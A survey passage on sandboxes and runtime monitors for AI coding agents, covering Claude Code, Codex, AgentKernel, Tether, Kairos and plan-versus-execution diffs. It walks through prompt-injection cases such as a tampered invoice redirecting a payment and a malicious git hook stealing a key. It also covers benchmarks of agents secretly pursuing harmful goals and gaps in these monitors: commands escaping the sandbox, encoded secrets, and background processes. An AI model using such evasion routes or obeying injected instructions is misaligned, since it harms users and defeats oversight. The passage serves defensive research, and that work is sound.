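Neither kind of environment protects the secrets that people put inside it. OpenAI provides an example container for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if someone turns off Codex's own sandbox in that container, a malicious project could steal anything inside, including the user's Codex credentials. Anthropic suggests keeping keys in a proxy outside the agent's environment, which adds them to outgoing requests, although the agent can still make harmful requests through the proxy. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running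 agent-written code in virtual machines, with outgoing connections only to approved destinations.

### Sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents run shell commands all the time, so their makers have had to choose among these mechanisms. Both Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, on macOS. On Linux they use bubblewrap, a program that builds a restricted environment from namespaces. Their defaults differ:

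| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Linux mechanism | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Where commands can write | The working directory and a temporary directory | The workspace, including temporary directories |
| Network | Through a proxy that asks about each new domain | Off |

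Codex changed its Linux sandbox mechanism fairly recently. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes a version that used Landlock for files and seccomp to block the network.

In both products, the restrictions also apply to programs that a command starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists the version-control program git, package managers and test runners as examples. This matters for coding agents because a single command to install a package may run code from dozens of unknown authors.

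Claude Code's sandbox covers only part of what the agent does. According to Anthropic, the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, the built-in reading tool can still open it unless a separate rule blocks that too. Anthropic advises users who want one boundary around everything to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

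Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can also read most of the computer by default. They could find an access token in another project's folder, much as the agent at PocketOS found one on its user's machine. The network restrictions would then have to prevent the command from using or leaking it. Anthropic warns that the proxy approves connections by the hostname the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a malicious program may be able to reach servers that aren't on the allowlist. Allowing broad domains such as github.com is also risky, because an attacker can have an account there.

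#### When a command leaves the sandbox

Some legitimate commands fail inside a sandbox, so both products have ways to run a command outside it. In Claude Code, the model can analyse the failure and propose to run the command again without the sandbox. Anthropic lists several possible outcomes, depending on the mode the user has chosen:

- In the manual mode, the user has to approve the retry.
- In "auto" mode, a separate classifier model evaluates the command.
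- In the mode that bypasses permissions, the command runs without a prompt.

A permission that the user granted earlier can also apply to the retry. If a rule allows every `curl` command, `curl` can then run with no sandbox and no prompt. Many users who wrote such a rule probably thought they were only avoiding repeated questions.

In auto mode, the operating system enforces the boundary, but a fallible model can decide whether a command has to stay inside it. The sandbox also fails open by default, so if a required program such as bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox. Administrators can use one setting to disable retries outside the sandbox and another to make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start.

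By default, Codex asks the user before it runs a command outside the sandbox. OpenAI also offers an automatic reviewer, another model that considers only actions that already need approval. If the reviewer times out or gives a malformed answer, the action doesn't run, but a mistaken approval still lets it through.

Codex makes some folders read-only even inside the workspace, including `.git`, which holds a project's version history, and `.codex`, which can hold Codex's own settings. This seems wise, because a command that changed these files might affect what other programs do later, outside the sandbox. If a user turns on network access without also turning on Codex's network proxy, commands have unrestricted access to the internet. For its own staff, OpenAI requires Codex to run in one of the two sandboxed modes and to get approval before contacting unfamiliar domains.

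Published measurements of these sandboxes mostly concern convenience. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal tests. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops. Anthropic says the sandbox has minimal effect on speed, though some file operations are slightly slower.

### AgentKernel's kernel-hook layer

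The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex give every command in a session roughly the same permissions. A command that adds up invoices can therefore write anywhere in the workspace and connect to any server the user has approved for another purpose. In *AgentKernel*, a research design for an operating-system layer for agents, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose setting new limits for each tool call. One part of the design controls system calls.

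Before a tool runs, rules outside the kernel check whether the agent may make the call. Unclear or high-impact cases can also go to a language model. A privileged background program then enforces the decision in four steps:

1. It computes a list of the file paths, network destinations and domain-name lookups that this call may use.
2. It loads the list into eBPF programs or other kernel hooks.
3. It starts the tool and monitors every process the tool creates, all of which have the same limits.
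4. If a process violates the limits, it pauses the process and then takes further action.

The list comes from the permissions that appear both in the agent's signed identity, which sets out the most the agent may ever do, and in the developer's declaration of what the tool needs. If the invoice script's declaration covers the invoice folder and the accounting service, but the agent's permissions cover only the folder, the script can read the invoices but not post the total. If the agent may do far more than the script needs, the declaration sets the limit.

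Gating system calls would stop a tool that looks harmless in the tool call but secretly starts another program to send files elsewhere. Zou and colleagues claim that no process started by a tool can make a system call outside the list of allowed calls, however the tool works. This guarantee assumes that the host's kernel works correctly and that the agent has no other way to reach tools or stored data. It also assumes that an attacker can't change the eBPF programs, which requires kernel-level privileges.

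Zou and colleagues allow "eBPF probes or system hooks" and describe pausing processes that break the rules, so whether the layer prevents violations or only interrupts them depends on the implementation. An eBPF program attached to a security-module hook can refuse an operation before it happens. A program that only observes system calls may report a violation after the kernel has started to carry it out, and pausing the process then might be too late to keep a secret from leaving the machine.

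The case for AgentKernel rests on its architecture and an informal security argument, and Zou and colleagues leave machine-checked proofs to later work. They also note that eBPF has limited support on macOS and Windows, where the design would need a different mechanism with equally strong guarantees. (Another layer compares the agent's plan with a record of what its tools did.)

The list is also only as narrow as the developer's declaration and the agent's permissions allow, and developers whose tools keep getting blocked may declare more than they need.

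### The right and the wrong payment make the same calls

Even a perfect list of permitted files and servers can't prevent some harmful actions. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to upload a harmless status report to a website. After doing so, it copies a confidential inventory into the report file and uploads the file again. The command, file name and destination are the same both times, so a fixed list of permitted files and destinations allows both uploads. Sistla and colleagues criticise NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system that restricts what agents can do, for relying on such lists, which keep no record of earlier actions.

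A gate can catch the second upload if it records where the contents of each file came from. Tether does this by inferring actions such as "copy" and "upload" from the traced calls.

Memory of this kind doesn't solve the invoice problem. Suppose the agent pays by running a script that reads the invoice, connects to the bank and sends a payment request. The script pays the supplier if the agent ignores the injected sentence, and the attacker if the agent follows it. In both cases the script calls `openat` and `read` on the same invoice, `connect` with the bank's address and `sendto` with a block of encrypted data. Both account numbers come from the same document, so a record of the data's source would also be identical.

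Only the encrypted data differs, and the kernel can't read it. Even a gate where the request is still readable would need a reliable record of which account the employee meant to pay, and software that can parse the bank's message format.

Zou and colleagues describe enforcement that relies only on system calls as "semantically blind". They compare it to a network firewall that filters individual packets and can't recognise a malicious database command inside one. The kernel treats an injected instruction as ordinary text in an ordinary file, and reading it breaks no rule about files.

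The same is true of the receipt. An email to the colleague and an email with a second, hidden recipient both go to the company's mail server over an encrypted connection. The second email may be a few bytes longer, but a longer greeting could have the same effect. A system-call gate could close the most direct route for stolen data by stopping the script from contacting the attacker's own server, but it can't stop the script from sending the data through the company's mail server.

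## Running commands on a private copy and releasing their effects

A system-call gate decides on each call as it happens, often before it is clear what the whole command will do. Software can instead run the command on a private copy of the user's files, examine the changes, and apply them to the real files or discard them. Engineers call this staging. It works well for files, which are easy to copy and restore, but less well for payments and emails, which nobody can take back.

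### Why the text of a command is not enough

Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes:

`make clean && make`

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which the command `make clean` has very different effects. The command runs a recipe named "clean" from a project file called the Makefile. The recipe deletes only the build folder in one project, but deletes the source code and version history in the other. A gate that checks only the command has to treat both projects the same way.

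Different commands can also have the same effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that a filter against deletion would have to recognise `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and countless others. They studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and in 52 of them a filter that judged the command's text was one of the causes. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss. (People probably post about disasters more often than about near misses.)

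A language model could try to predict a command's effects from the files it refers to. Wu and colleagues compared prediction with observation in 102 tasks where the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With a language model as the approver, the results depended on what it read:

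| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented about as much harm as observations (the difference is four tasks), but an approver given predictions still blocked most of the harmless commands. It could tell harmful commands from their harmless twins only when it had a record of what the tool did. Caper, which Wu and colleagues built on this result, isn't a deterministic control because it leaves the final decision to the model, but a fixed policy can use the same kind of record.

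The difficulty is that running a command to find out what it does may cause the damage the check was meant to prevent.

### Staging files and holding requests

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes try, a tool that stages the file changes of almost any Linux command. It uses OverlayFS, a part of the Linux kernel that shows a program two layers of files as one. The lower layer contains the real files, which the program can't change. The upper layer starts empty.

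When the program opens a file, the kernel looks in the upper layer first and then in the lower one. If the program changes the file, the kernel puts the new version in the upper layer. If the program deletes it, the kernel adds a whiteout, a marker that hides the original without removing it. This design is called copy-on-write because the kernel copies a file only when the program changes it.

Running the harmful `make clean` this way would leave whiteouts in the upper layer for the source code and version history. The user could then discard that layer and lose nothing. If the user accepts the changes, `try` moves the new files into place and deletes the originals that have whiteouts.

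Most of the programs that Lamprou and colleagues ran under `try` took 1.0 to 8.3 times as long as usual. `git` and `patch` took about 70 and 83 times as long, probably because setting up the layers takes much longer than running such short commands. They designed `try` to protect against accidents, and they exclude programs that deliberately evade it. A gate for agents has to handle such programs too, so it needs further monitoring and a stronger boundary.

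A private copy cannot include remote systems such as a bank's, so network traffic usually goes through a proxy that holds each outgoing request until the gate decides whether to forward or drop it.

A system that stages only files can still leak secrets. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it reduced harm from 71.6% to 35.3% on tasks with deleted or overwritten files. On SABER, a benchmark that also includes leaks, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval step. Wu and colleagues blame credentials that had already left the machine. The two runs used different agent software, so the small increase means little, but YoloFS showed no sign of a benefit on SABER.

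### How Tether turns system calls into actions

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, combines a copy-on-write layer with a proxy and leaves the decision to a fixed policy. It handles each command in five steps:

1. It starts the command in a fresh layer based on try.
2. It traces the system calls of the command and the processes it starts, while the proxy holds any outgoing requests.
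3. It translates the trace into abstract actions, such as "copy this file to that one".
4. It checks each action against the policy and updates its security labels.
5. If the policy allowed every action, it applies the file changes. Otherwise it discards them.

A program may need a reply from the network before it can finish, so when the proxy receives a request, Tether checks everything the command has done so far and forwards the request if the policy allows it. If the command later breaks a rule, Tether can discard the file changes but can't recall the request.

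For the translation, Tether keeps a list of the files each process has read. If a process then writes to a file, Tether records a plain write if the list is empty, a copy if it contains one file, and a concatenation if it contains several. If the process sends data to a server, Tether records an upload (`uploadNet`) of every file on the list. If it prints something, Tether records that the agent has read the files on the list, because the output goes into the model's context. When one program passes data to another through a pipe, Tether passes the list along too.

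The policy uses information-flow labels, which describe how sensitive or trustworthy a piece of data is and stay with the data as it moves. In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, confidentiality has four levels:

Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret

A second label marks data as trusted or untrusted. In the rules below, σ(f) is the label of file f, T is the combined label of everything the agent has read, and ⊔ gives the stricter of two labels.

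| Action | Change to the labels |
|---|---|
| read(a) | T becomes T ⊔ σ(a) |
| write(b) | σ(b) becomes σ(b) ⊔ T |
| copy(a, b) | σ(b) becomes σ(a) |
| concatenate(a and b, c) | σ(c) becomes σ(a) ⊔ σ(b) |
| uploadNet(a, server) | No change |

(The full rules for copying and concatenating also take account of the destination folder's label.)

### The same upload, first allowed and then denied

In the status-report example from the discussion of system calls, an agent may upload a harmless report to api.github.com but must not send the company's inventory there. At the start, the inventory is labelled Sensitive and the report is labelled Public. One rule allows an upload only if the file is labelled Public.

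| Command | Inferred action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | uploadNet(report, api.github.com) | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | uploadNet(report, api.github.com) | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

Tether infers the same action from both uploads, and only the label has changed. Copying the inventory is allowed because the user may want the agent to work with it locally.

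The same rule works if the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, because the label moves with each copy. The agent can still upload an unrelated file made from a public template.

A gate that only logs events has more trouble with such chains. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon Web Services whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls. Dogwood keeps no label for each file, so a rule must list every step by which the inventory could have reached the report. With m kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to k steps takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. For three kinds of action and four steps, that is 120 patterns, and a five-step chain would match none of them. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block the file made from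 the public template.

The agent could also print the inventory and then type parts of it into a request, but printing it raises T to Sensitive. The fuller upload rule checks both T and the file's label, so the agent can no longer upload anything to that site, even a public file.

### Treating possible data flows as real

System calls show that a program read `a.txt` and then wrote `b.txt`, but not whether the new bytes depend on the old ones. No method can determine this for every program. Tether always treats them as dependent, so `b.txt` gets the label of `a.txt` even if the program only wrote the date.

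Because of this deliberate over-approximation, an agent can't hide a secret by using a script to compress, encrypt or reword it. The script has to read the secret file before writing the result, so the result gets the same label.

The drawback is false alarms. For example, `grep -r` searches every file in a folder. If one of those files is secret, Tether treats the agent as having read it, even if the search found no match in it, and may block the agent's later actions.

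Like FORGE, Tether assumes that anything the agent has read may influence what it writes or sends later. But T rises only when a file's contents reach the agent, so it can copy a sensitive file from one folder to another without losing its ability to upload public files.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, so the definitions in the proofs are also the ones that make the decisions. They proved four general properties:

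- Adding a rule that allows an action can't override a rule that denies it.
- If one policy requires another, no local rule can bypass the required policy.
- The order of the rules doesn't matter.
- A denied action leaves the labels unchanged.

They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their tests. One is that Secret data never leaves the local network, and Sensitive data reaches only local machines and the application's own services. Another is that an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights. The proofs hold for sequences of actions of any length. A language model helped write them, which is safe because Lean rejects any proof that contains an error.

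The proofs are about abstract actions, not system calls, so they would still hold even if Tether's translation missed some way of copying a file. The copy would then keep its Public label, and the agent could upload it.

Sistla and colleagues therefore tested the translation separately. They generated random chains of file operations, carried out each step with a randomly chosen Linux mechanism, and checked that Tether reached the expected labels and decision. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to steal a file or alter a protected one. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the researchers closed gaps such as missing support for hard links, which give one file a second name. A second model discarded any attempt that it judged to be outside Tether's scope, so the final zero excludes those attempts. Tether completely blocks the Linux features that transfer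 data without the usual read and write calls.

### Tether's results and the attacks left out

Sistla and colleagues used two benchmarks in which an agent either does an ordinary task or secretly pursues a harmful goal alongside it. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering on simulated production services. The researchers replayed recorded runs through Tether and two versions of Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier model described earlier. One version used only the default rules, and the other also received Tether's policy as text.

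| Benchmark and monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, auto mode | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, auto mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena, Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena, auto mode | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

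Tether caught every attack, but on LinuxArena the classifier with the policy missed only two and blocked far fewer ordinary runs than Tether did. The case for Tether is much stronger on MonitoringBenchHonest, where the same classifier missed 35 attacks.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files and seven from contact with undeclared servers. Sistla and colleagues reasonably argue that Tether was right to stop both. The other 17 came from reads of sensitive files, for instance by `grep -r`.

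The perfect score covers only attacks that Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes or database queries, because tracing stops when the main command ends and Tether can't follow data inside a database. They also left out attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as putting malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit.

They give the sizes of these groups as percentages, without counts. On MonitoringBenchHonest, 28.2% of runs could be judged only by someone who understood the content, and another 36.3% involved background processes or databases. On LinuxArena, the figures were 22.1% and 71.5%. If all four percentages are shares of the runs they could replay, the perfect score applies to about 36% of those runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 6% on LinuxArena.

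Stricter rules can catch the background and database cases by blocking all such activity, but they would also block a lot of ordinary server work. Sistla and colleagues don't report how much.

The in-scope figures may also be somewhat optimistic. Sistla and colleagues set each task's labels without using information about the attacks, but they refined the shared rules by running them on benchmark traces. The runs were also recordings, so the agents couldn't try something else after an action was blocked. Ray identified the same problem with ungated logs.

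Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden when attacks are rare. If one task in 1,000 were an attack, a gate that caught every attack and wrongly blocked 4.7% of other tasks would produce about 47 false alarms for each attack.

### Postponing the decision in Kairos

Tether approves or rejects each command by the time it ends, but some actions look harmless until a later command runs. *Kairos*, by Hempel, Loose and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who asks an agent to set up a software project. The agent reads an online guide, controlled by Eve, that recommends a pre-commit hook, a script that the version-control program git runs before it records a set of changes. Eve's hook steals Alice's private key, but refusing all such hooks would break legitimate work because many projects use them.

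Kairos can release an effect, refuse it, or defer the decision. Here it defers by putting the hook into a staged copy of the project, and the agent continues as if the hook were in place. When the agent later records its changes, the hook runs and tries to send the key to Eve. The policy refuses that request, which gives Kairos good evidence for discarding the hook.

Continuing on a state that may later be discarded is called speculative execution. How Kairos holds an effect in the meantime depends on its type:

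| Effect | What happens while the decision is open |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | Kairos applies the change to the staged copy |
| Sending a request that changes something, such as a payment | The proxy holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Fetching a web page | The agent waits, because it needs the real reply |

In Kairos, the agent runs unmodified in a microVM. It can reach its project folder and the network only through Kairos, so a tool call and a script produce the same kinds of events. Kairos's proxy decrypts all web traffic, while Tether's currently decrypts only requests to simulated servers.

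For each effect, a written policy answers three questions in order:

1. Does an explicit rule forbid it? If so, Kairos refuses.
2. Do the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source?
3. May the destination receive the data?

Kairos releases the effect if the second and third answers are both yes, and defers it otherwise. For example, it would normally release a request to an address in the user's task, but would defer the same request to an address from an email.

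A "decision oracle" decides the deferred cases. It can be a person or another policy engine, but in the tests it was a language model, usually GPT-4.1. It receives the user's task, the policy, the sequence of events and the source of each value. It can release only what the policy deferred, so it cannot overturn a refusal. If its answer is malformed or the call fails, Kairos refuses the effect.

Suppose the invoice agent proposes a payment to an account number that appears only in the invoice. The policy defers the payment, and the proxy reports to the agent that the payment succeeded. The agent then tries to email the receipt. Because Kairos keeps only one set of speculative changes open at a time, this second state-changing request forces the oracle to approve or reject the payment before the email can go out. If the oracle rejects the payment, Kairos sends the agent a message that it never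 happened, but can't erase the false confirmation from the agent's context.

### Confinement is guaranteed, authorization is not

Hempel and colleagues distinguish two properties, one of which is confinement. Confinement means that every effect leaving the microVM passes through Kairos, no effect becomes irreversible before Kairos releases it, and nobody outside observes a refused effect. It holds even if the agent is completely hostile, and regardless of what the oracle decides.

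The guarantee assumes that the host machine and Kairos work correctly and that the microVM has no other connection to the outside. It also assumes that the company providing the agent's model doesn't work with the attacker, because Kairos logs the traffic to that company but lets it through.

Authorization means releasing only the effects that the user would want and the policy would allow. Hempel and colleagues don't guarantee this, because it depends on the policy, the oracle's judgement, and whether Kairos correctly identifies where values came from. They can only measure how often authorization fails.

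### Kairos, Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo

Hempel and colleagues compared Kairos with Progent, whose tool-call policies a model writes from the user's request, and with CaMeL. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. It then runs the program under information-flow rules, while a separate model processes the untrusted text. These are the results with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

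| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks. Kairos let a few more attacks through without visibly reducing ordinary task completion. Completion rose from 82.7% to 85.1%, but each configuration ran only once, so the rise is probably chance. Completion under attack improved more, plausibly because an agent that follows an injection often abandons the user's task, whereas Kairos tells the agent to continue with the original request when it refuses an effect.

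Progent's result here is worse than the 1.0% measured by Shi and colleagues, who built it. The two tests used different setups, so Progent's rank here may depend on how it was configured.

Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict variant that refused everything the policy would have deferred. Attack success didn't change measurably, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The fixed policy therefore provided nearly all the security, and deferral and the oracle allowed the agent to complete more ordinary tasks. In ordinary runs of the full system, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the oracle, which refused only one of the rest.

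None of these runs tested the microVM boundary, because AgentDojo simulates its tools inside one program. An adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event, and the policy specified which tools were reversible and which argument gave the destination. In a real deployment, Kairos would receive file operations and web requests without tool names or labelled arguments. It would probably have to defer more decisions, and the oracle would have less information. The results are good evidence for the decision procedure, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work on real traffic.

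### Open-ended tasks, adaptive attacks and speed

AgentDyn's tasks are more open-ended, and the agent has to keep planning as it finds new information. With GPT-4o as the agent, Kairos reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, while ordinary task completion fell only from 53.3% to 51.7%. Progent also reduced attack success to 1.7%, but the agent completed only 6.7% of ordinary tasks. Hempel and colleagues left out CaMeL because its program is set before the task begins.

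Under attack, Kairos reduced task completion on AgentDyn from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks kept 90% of their utility when they continued past one held effect and 62% when they continued past two or more. Kairos defers again each time the agent uses the same untrusted value, because releasing an effect doesn't make its values trusted.

On AutoDojo, where another model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence, attack success was 52.4% without a defence, 8.8% with Kairos and 7.7% with Progent. Ordinary task completion was 65.3% with Kairos and 63.2% with Progent, so the two defences performed similarly here. The attacker knew only whether each attempt had worked, and an attacker that knew the oracle's instructions might do better.

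The attacks that still got past Kairos exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document. In those tasks, the oracle treats the document's instructions as the user's own. If the user says "Pay this invoice", for example, the oracle might well release a payment to an account number that an attacker added to the invoice.

Kairos adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. Unlike the AgentDojo results, these figures come from the real file and network channels, but they exclude the oracle, whose calls increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. Sistla and colleagues give no comparable figure for Tether, but say its tracing tool slowed their experiments considerably.

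### Effects that nobody can stage

Once the bank has received a payment, neither Tether nor Kairos can undo it. Tether has to decide whether to let the request through as soon as the proxy receives it, using only what the command has done so far. Kairos can delay this decision a little by sending the agent a made-up reply, but only while the agent doesn't need the real one. If the bank's reply contains a reference number that has to go in the receipt, the agent can't write the receipt correctly until the payment has gone through.

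Even fetching a web page can irreversibly disclose data, because a script can put a stolen password in the address it requests. Kairos therefore decides whether to allow any such request before sending it. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by disconnecting the private copy from the network, but commands that need a live service then can't finish.

Other designs try to reverse effects afterwards. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, can roll back only local state. It holds external effects until the whole transaction passes its checks, and after releasing them it can only record them or try to compensate for them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes pairing every action that has side effects with a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment, but says that some actions have none.

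Compensation is also a new action that can fail. The bank may refuse the refund, or the attacker may already have withdrawn the money. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that deleting a record doesn't retract a message that someone has already received. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

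### State in outside services

Data loses its file's label when it moves into a database, because under Tether's rules uploading a file changes no labels. If a script stores sensitive rows in a database and later reads them back, the rows get whatever label the policy gave the whole database. An administrator can make that label strict, but then every query restricts what the agent may do next. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding actions for individual database operations, which would let Tether track separate rows and columns.

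Kairos has a similar limit. Its policy assigns one level of sensitivity and one clearance to each outside party, so it can't distinguish a harmless record in a customer database from a confidential one. It can hold a request to change a record, but it can't make a private copy of the database for the agent to work on. If the agent needs to read that record next, Kairos has to settle the change first or let the agent read the old value.

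### Values that the agent changes

Tether and Kairos differ most in how they trace data that the agent has altered. Tether follows processes and files and never compares values, so a private key keeps its label even after the agent encodes it.

Kairos can't observe what happens inside the microVM, so it compares the values that come out with those that went in. To decide whether a value came from a trusted source, it ignores capitalization and spaces and requires everything else to match. If the user writes "500 dollars" and the agent sends "500.00", the values don't match and Kairos may defer a legitimate payment. The deferral takes time and an oracle call, but it doesn't let an attack through.

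A failed match is more dangerous when Kairos is searching outgoing data for secrets, which it does by looking for pieces of text from sensitive sources. If a hijacked agent encodes Alice's key before sending it, the search finds nothing, and the policy can release the key to a trusted destination without consulting the oracle. Hempel and colleagues' authorization goal does not cover agents that deliberately disguise values. They considered labelling every effect with everything the agent had read, which would also cover disguised values, but Kairos would then defer almost every effect after the agent's first untrusted read.

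## Comparing what was approved with what was executed

Tether and Kairos check an agent's effects against a general policy, whereas a semantic execution diff checks them against the specific actions a user approved for one task.

This comparison has no standard name. AgentKernel's designers call their version plan–trace alignment. Bernstein's *Intent capsules*, the documentation for a tool that runs agents unattended, describes a signed record of the approved goal against which the tool checks each action. The idea is older than language models. Companies have long used "conformance checking", which *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes as comparing a log of real events with a prescribed process to find deviations.

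### Matching effects to approved actions

The comparison needs a list of approved actions and a list of observed effects in the order they happened. Each approved action has an operation (such as "send email"), limits on its arguments, and any actions that must come before it. The software then takes six steps:

1. Put both lists into canonical form, so that "500 dollars" and "500.00" count as the same amount.
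2. Pair effects with approved actions that have the same operation and whose limits they satisfy. Use each approved action once, and choose the pairs so that as many effects as possible have a partner.
3. Pair the leftover effects with leftover approved actions that have the same operation. Report each of these pairs as altered, and list the arguments that broke a limit.
4. Report any effect that still has no partner as extra.
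5. Report any approved action that still has no partner as missing.
6. Report an effect as reordered if it happened before an action that had to come first.

The pairing in step 2 matters when approvals overlap. Suppose the user approved one email to Dana and one to anybody in the finance department, where Dana works. If the software uses the wider approval for the email to Dana, a legitimate email to someone else in finance has no approval left and triggers a false alarm.

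In process mining, the study of business event logs, the standard technique for this comparison is called "alignment". *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) describes it as running the log and the process model side by side. At each point, both advance together, only the model advances (a step is missing from the log), or only the log advances (the log has an extra step). Each mismatch carries a penalty, and the software looks for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. Penalties can differ, so an unapproved payment could count for much more than an unapproved read.

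Alignments have no separate category for altered or reordered steps. An email with a wrong recipient shows up as one missing email and one extra email, so the procedure above handles these cases separately.

Finding an optimal alignment can be very hard when the process has choices and parallel branches. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that the problem is NP-complete even for fairly simple models called process trees, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Comparing the executed actions with a short list of approved ones is much easier.

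### The invoice with one recipient too many

Suppose the employee approves three actions, and the agent follows an instruction in the invoice to copy the receipt to an outside address.

| Approved | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | The agent read the invoice | Match |
| Pay 500 dollars to ACME-001 | The bank paid 500.00 to ACME-001 | Match |
| After the payment, email the receipt to the colleague only | After the payment, the receipt went to the colleague and an outside address | Altered: one recipient too many |

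A text comparison would also have flagged the harmless difference between "500 dollars" and "500.00". The diff would have shown an extra action if the agent had sent the outside copy as a separate email, and a reordered action if it had sent the receipt before paying.

The software can find the extra recipient only if the list of effects includes recipients. A trace of system calls doesn't include them, so the list has to come from somewhere the message is readable, such as a wrapper around the email tool, a proxy that decrypts the traffic, or the mail server's log.

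### Four strengths of comparison

Systems differ a lot in what they count as a match.

| Comparison | What counts as a match | Would it catch the extra recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal digests | The approved and executed actions have identical canonical bytes | Yes |
| Arguments within constraints | Every argument satisfies the approved limits | Yes, if the limits cover all recipients |
| Effects within an approved set | Every effect is on a list of permitted effects | Only if the list names recipients and not just the mail server |
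| A model's judgement | A model decides that the behaviour fits the request | Probably, but not reliably |

Agent Step-Up ties an approval to an action by requiring equal digests. This leaves no room for interpretation, but the user has to know every detail of the action in advance. Constraints allow some variation, such as any price up to 200 dollars.

Checking effects against an approved set is weaker because the set does not specify the order of effects or how many times each should occur. Two payments of 500 dollars to the supplier would pass the check even if only one was approved, and so would a payment without the email that should have followed it. AgentKernel's list of permitted files and servers for each tool call is such a set.

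These three comparisons are deterministic, but a comparison that uses a model to judge whether behaviour fits an ordinary-language request is not. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), for example, uses a model to judge whether a person's action and an agent's action express the same intent. Using a model this way seems reasonable for grading a benchmark, but it is risky for authorizing a payment.

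### Turning a request into a specification

The deterministic comparisons need a specification, but users mostly write requests that leave out details. "Pay this invoice and send Sam the receipt" doesn't specify which Sam, which account, or whether Sam's assistant may get a copy. Somebody or something has to infer those details, and may get them wrong. If a model gets them wrong, the comparison will check the agent's behaviour against the wrong specification.

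The approved plan and the executed actions can also differ in level of detail. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compares plans written by people with plans written by models, and uses a separate category for cases where the model splits one human step into several. If an employee approves "pay the invoice", the agent may look up the supplier, check the balance, create a payment and confirm it. A diff that allows only one effect for each approved step would report three extras.

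Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, avoid the translation by having people write the rules directly in terms of tools and their arguments. Their language can express, for instance, that every search must eventually lead to a citation:

G(search → F cite)

G means "at every point" and F means "at some later point". Software can check such a rule against a trace without calling a model. This works for a procedure that a company runs every day, but few people would write temporal logic for a one-off task such as paying an invoice.

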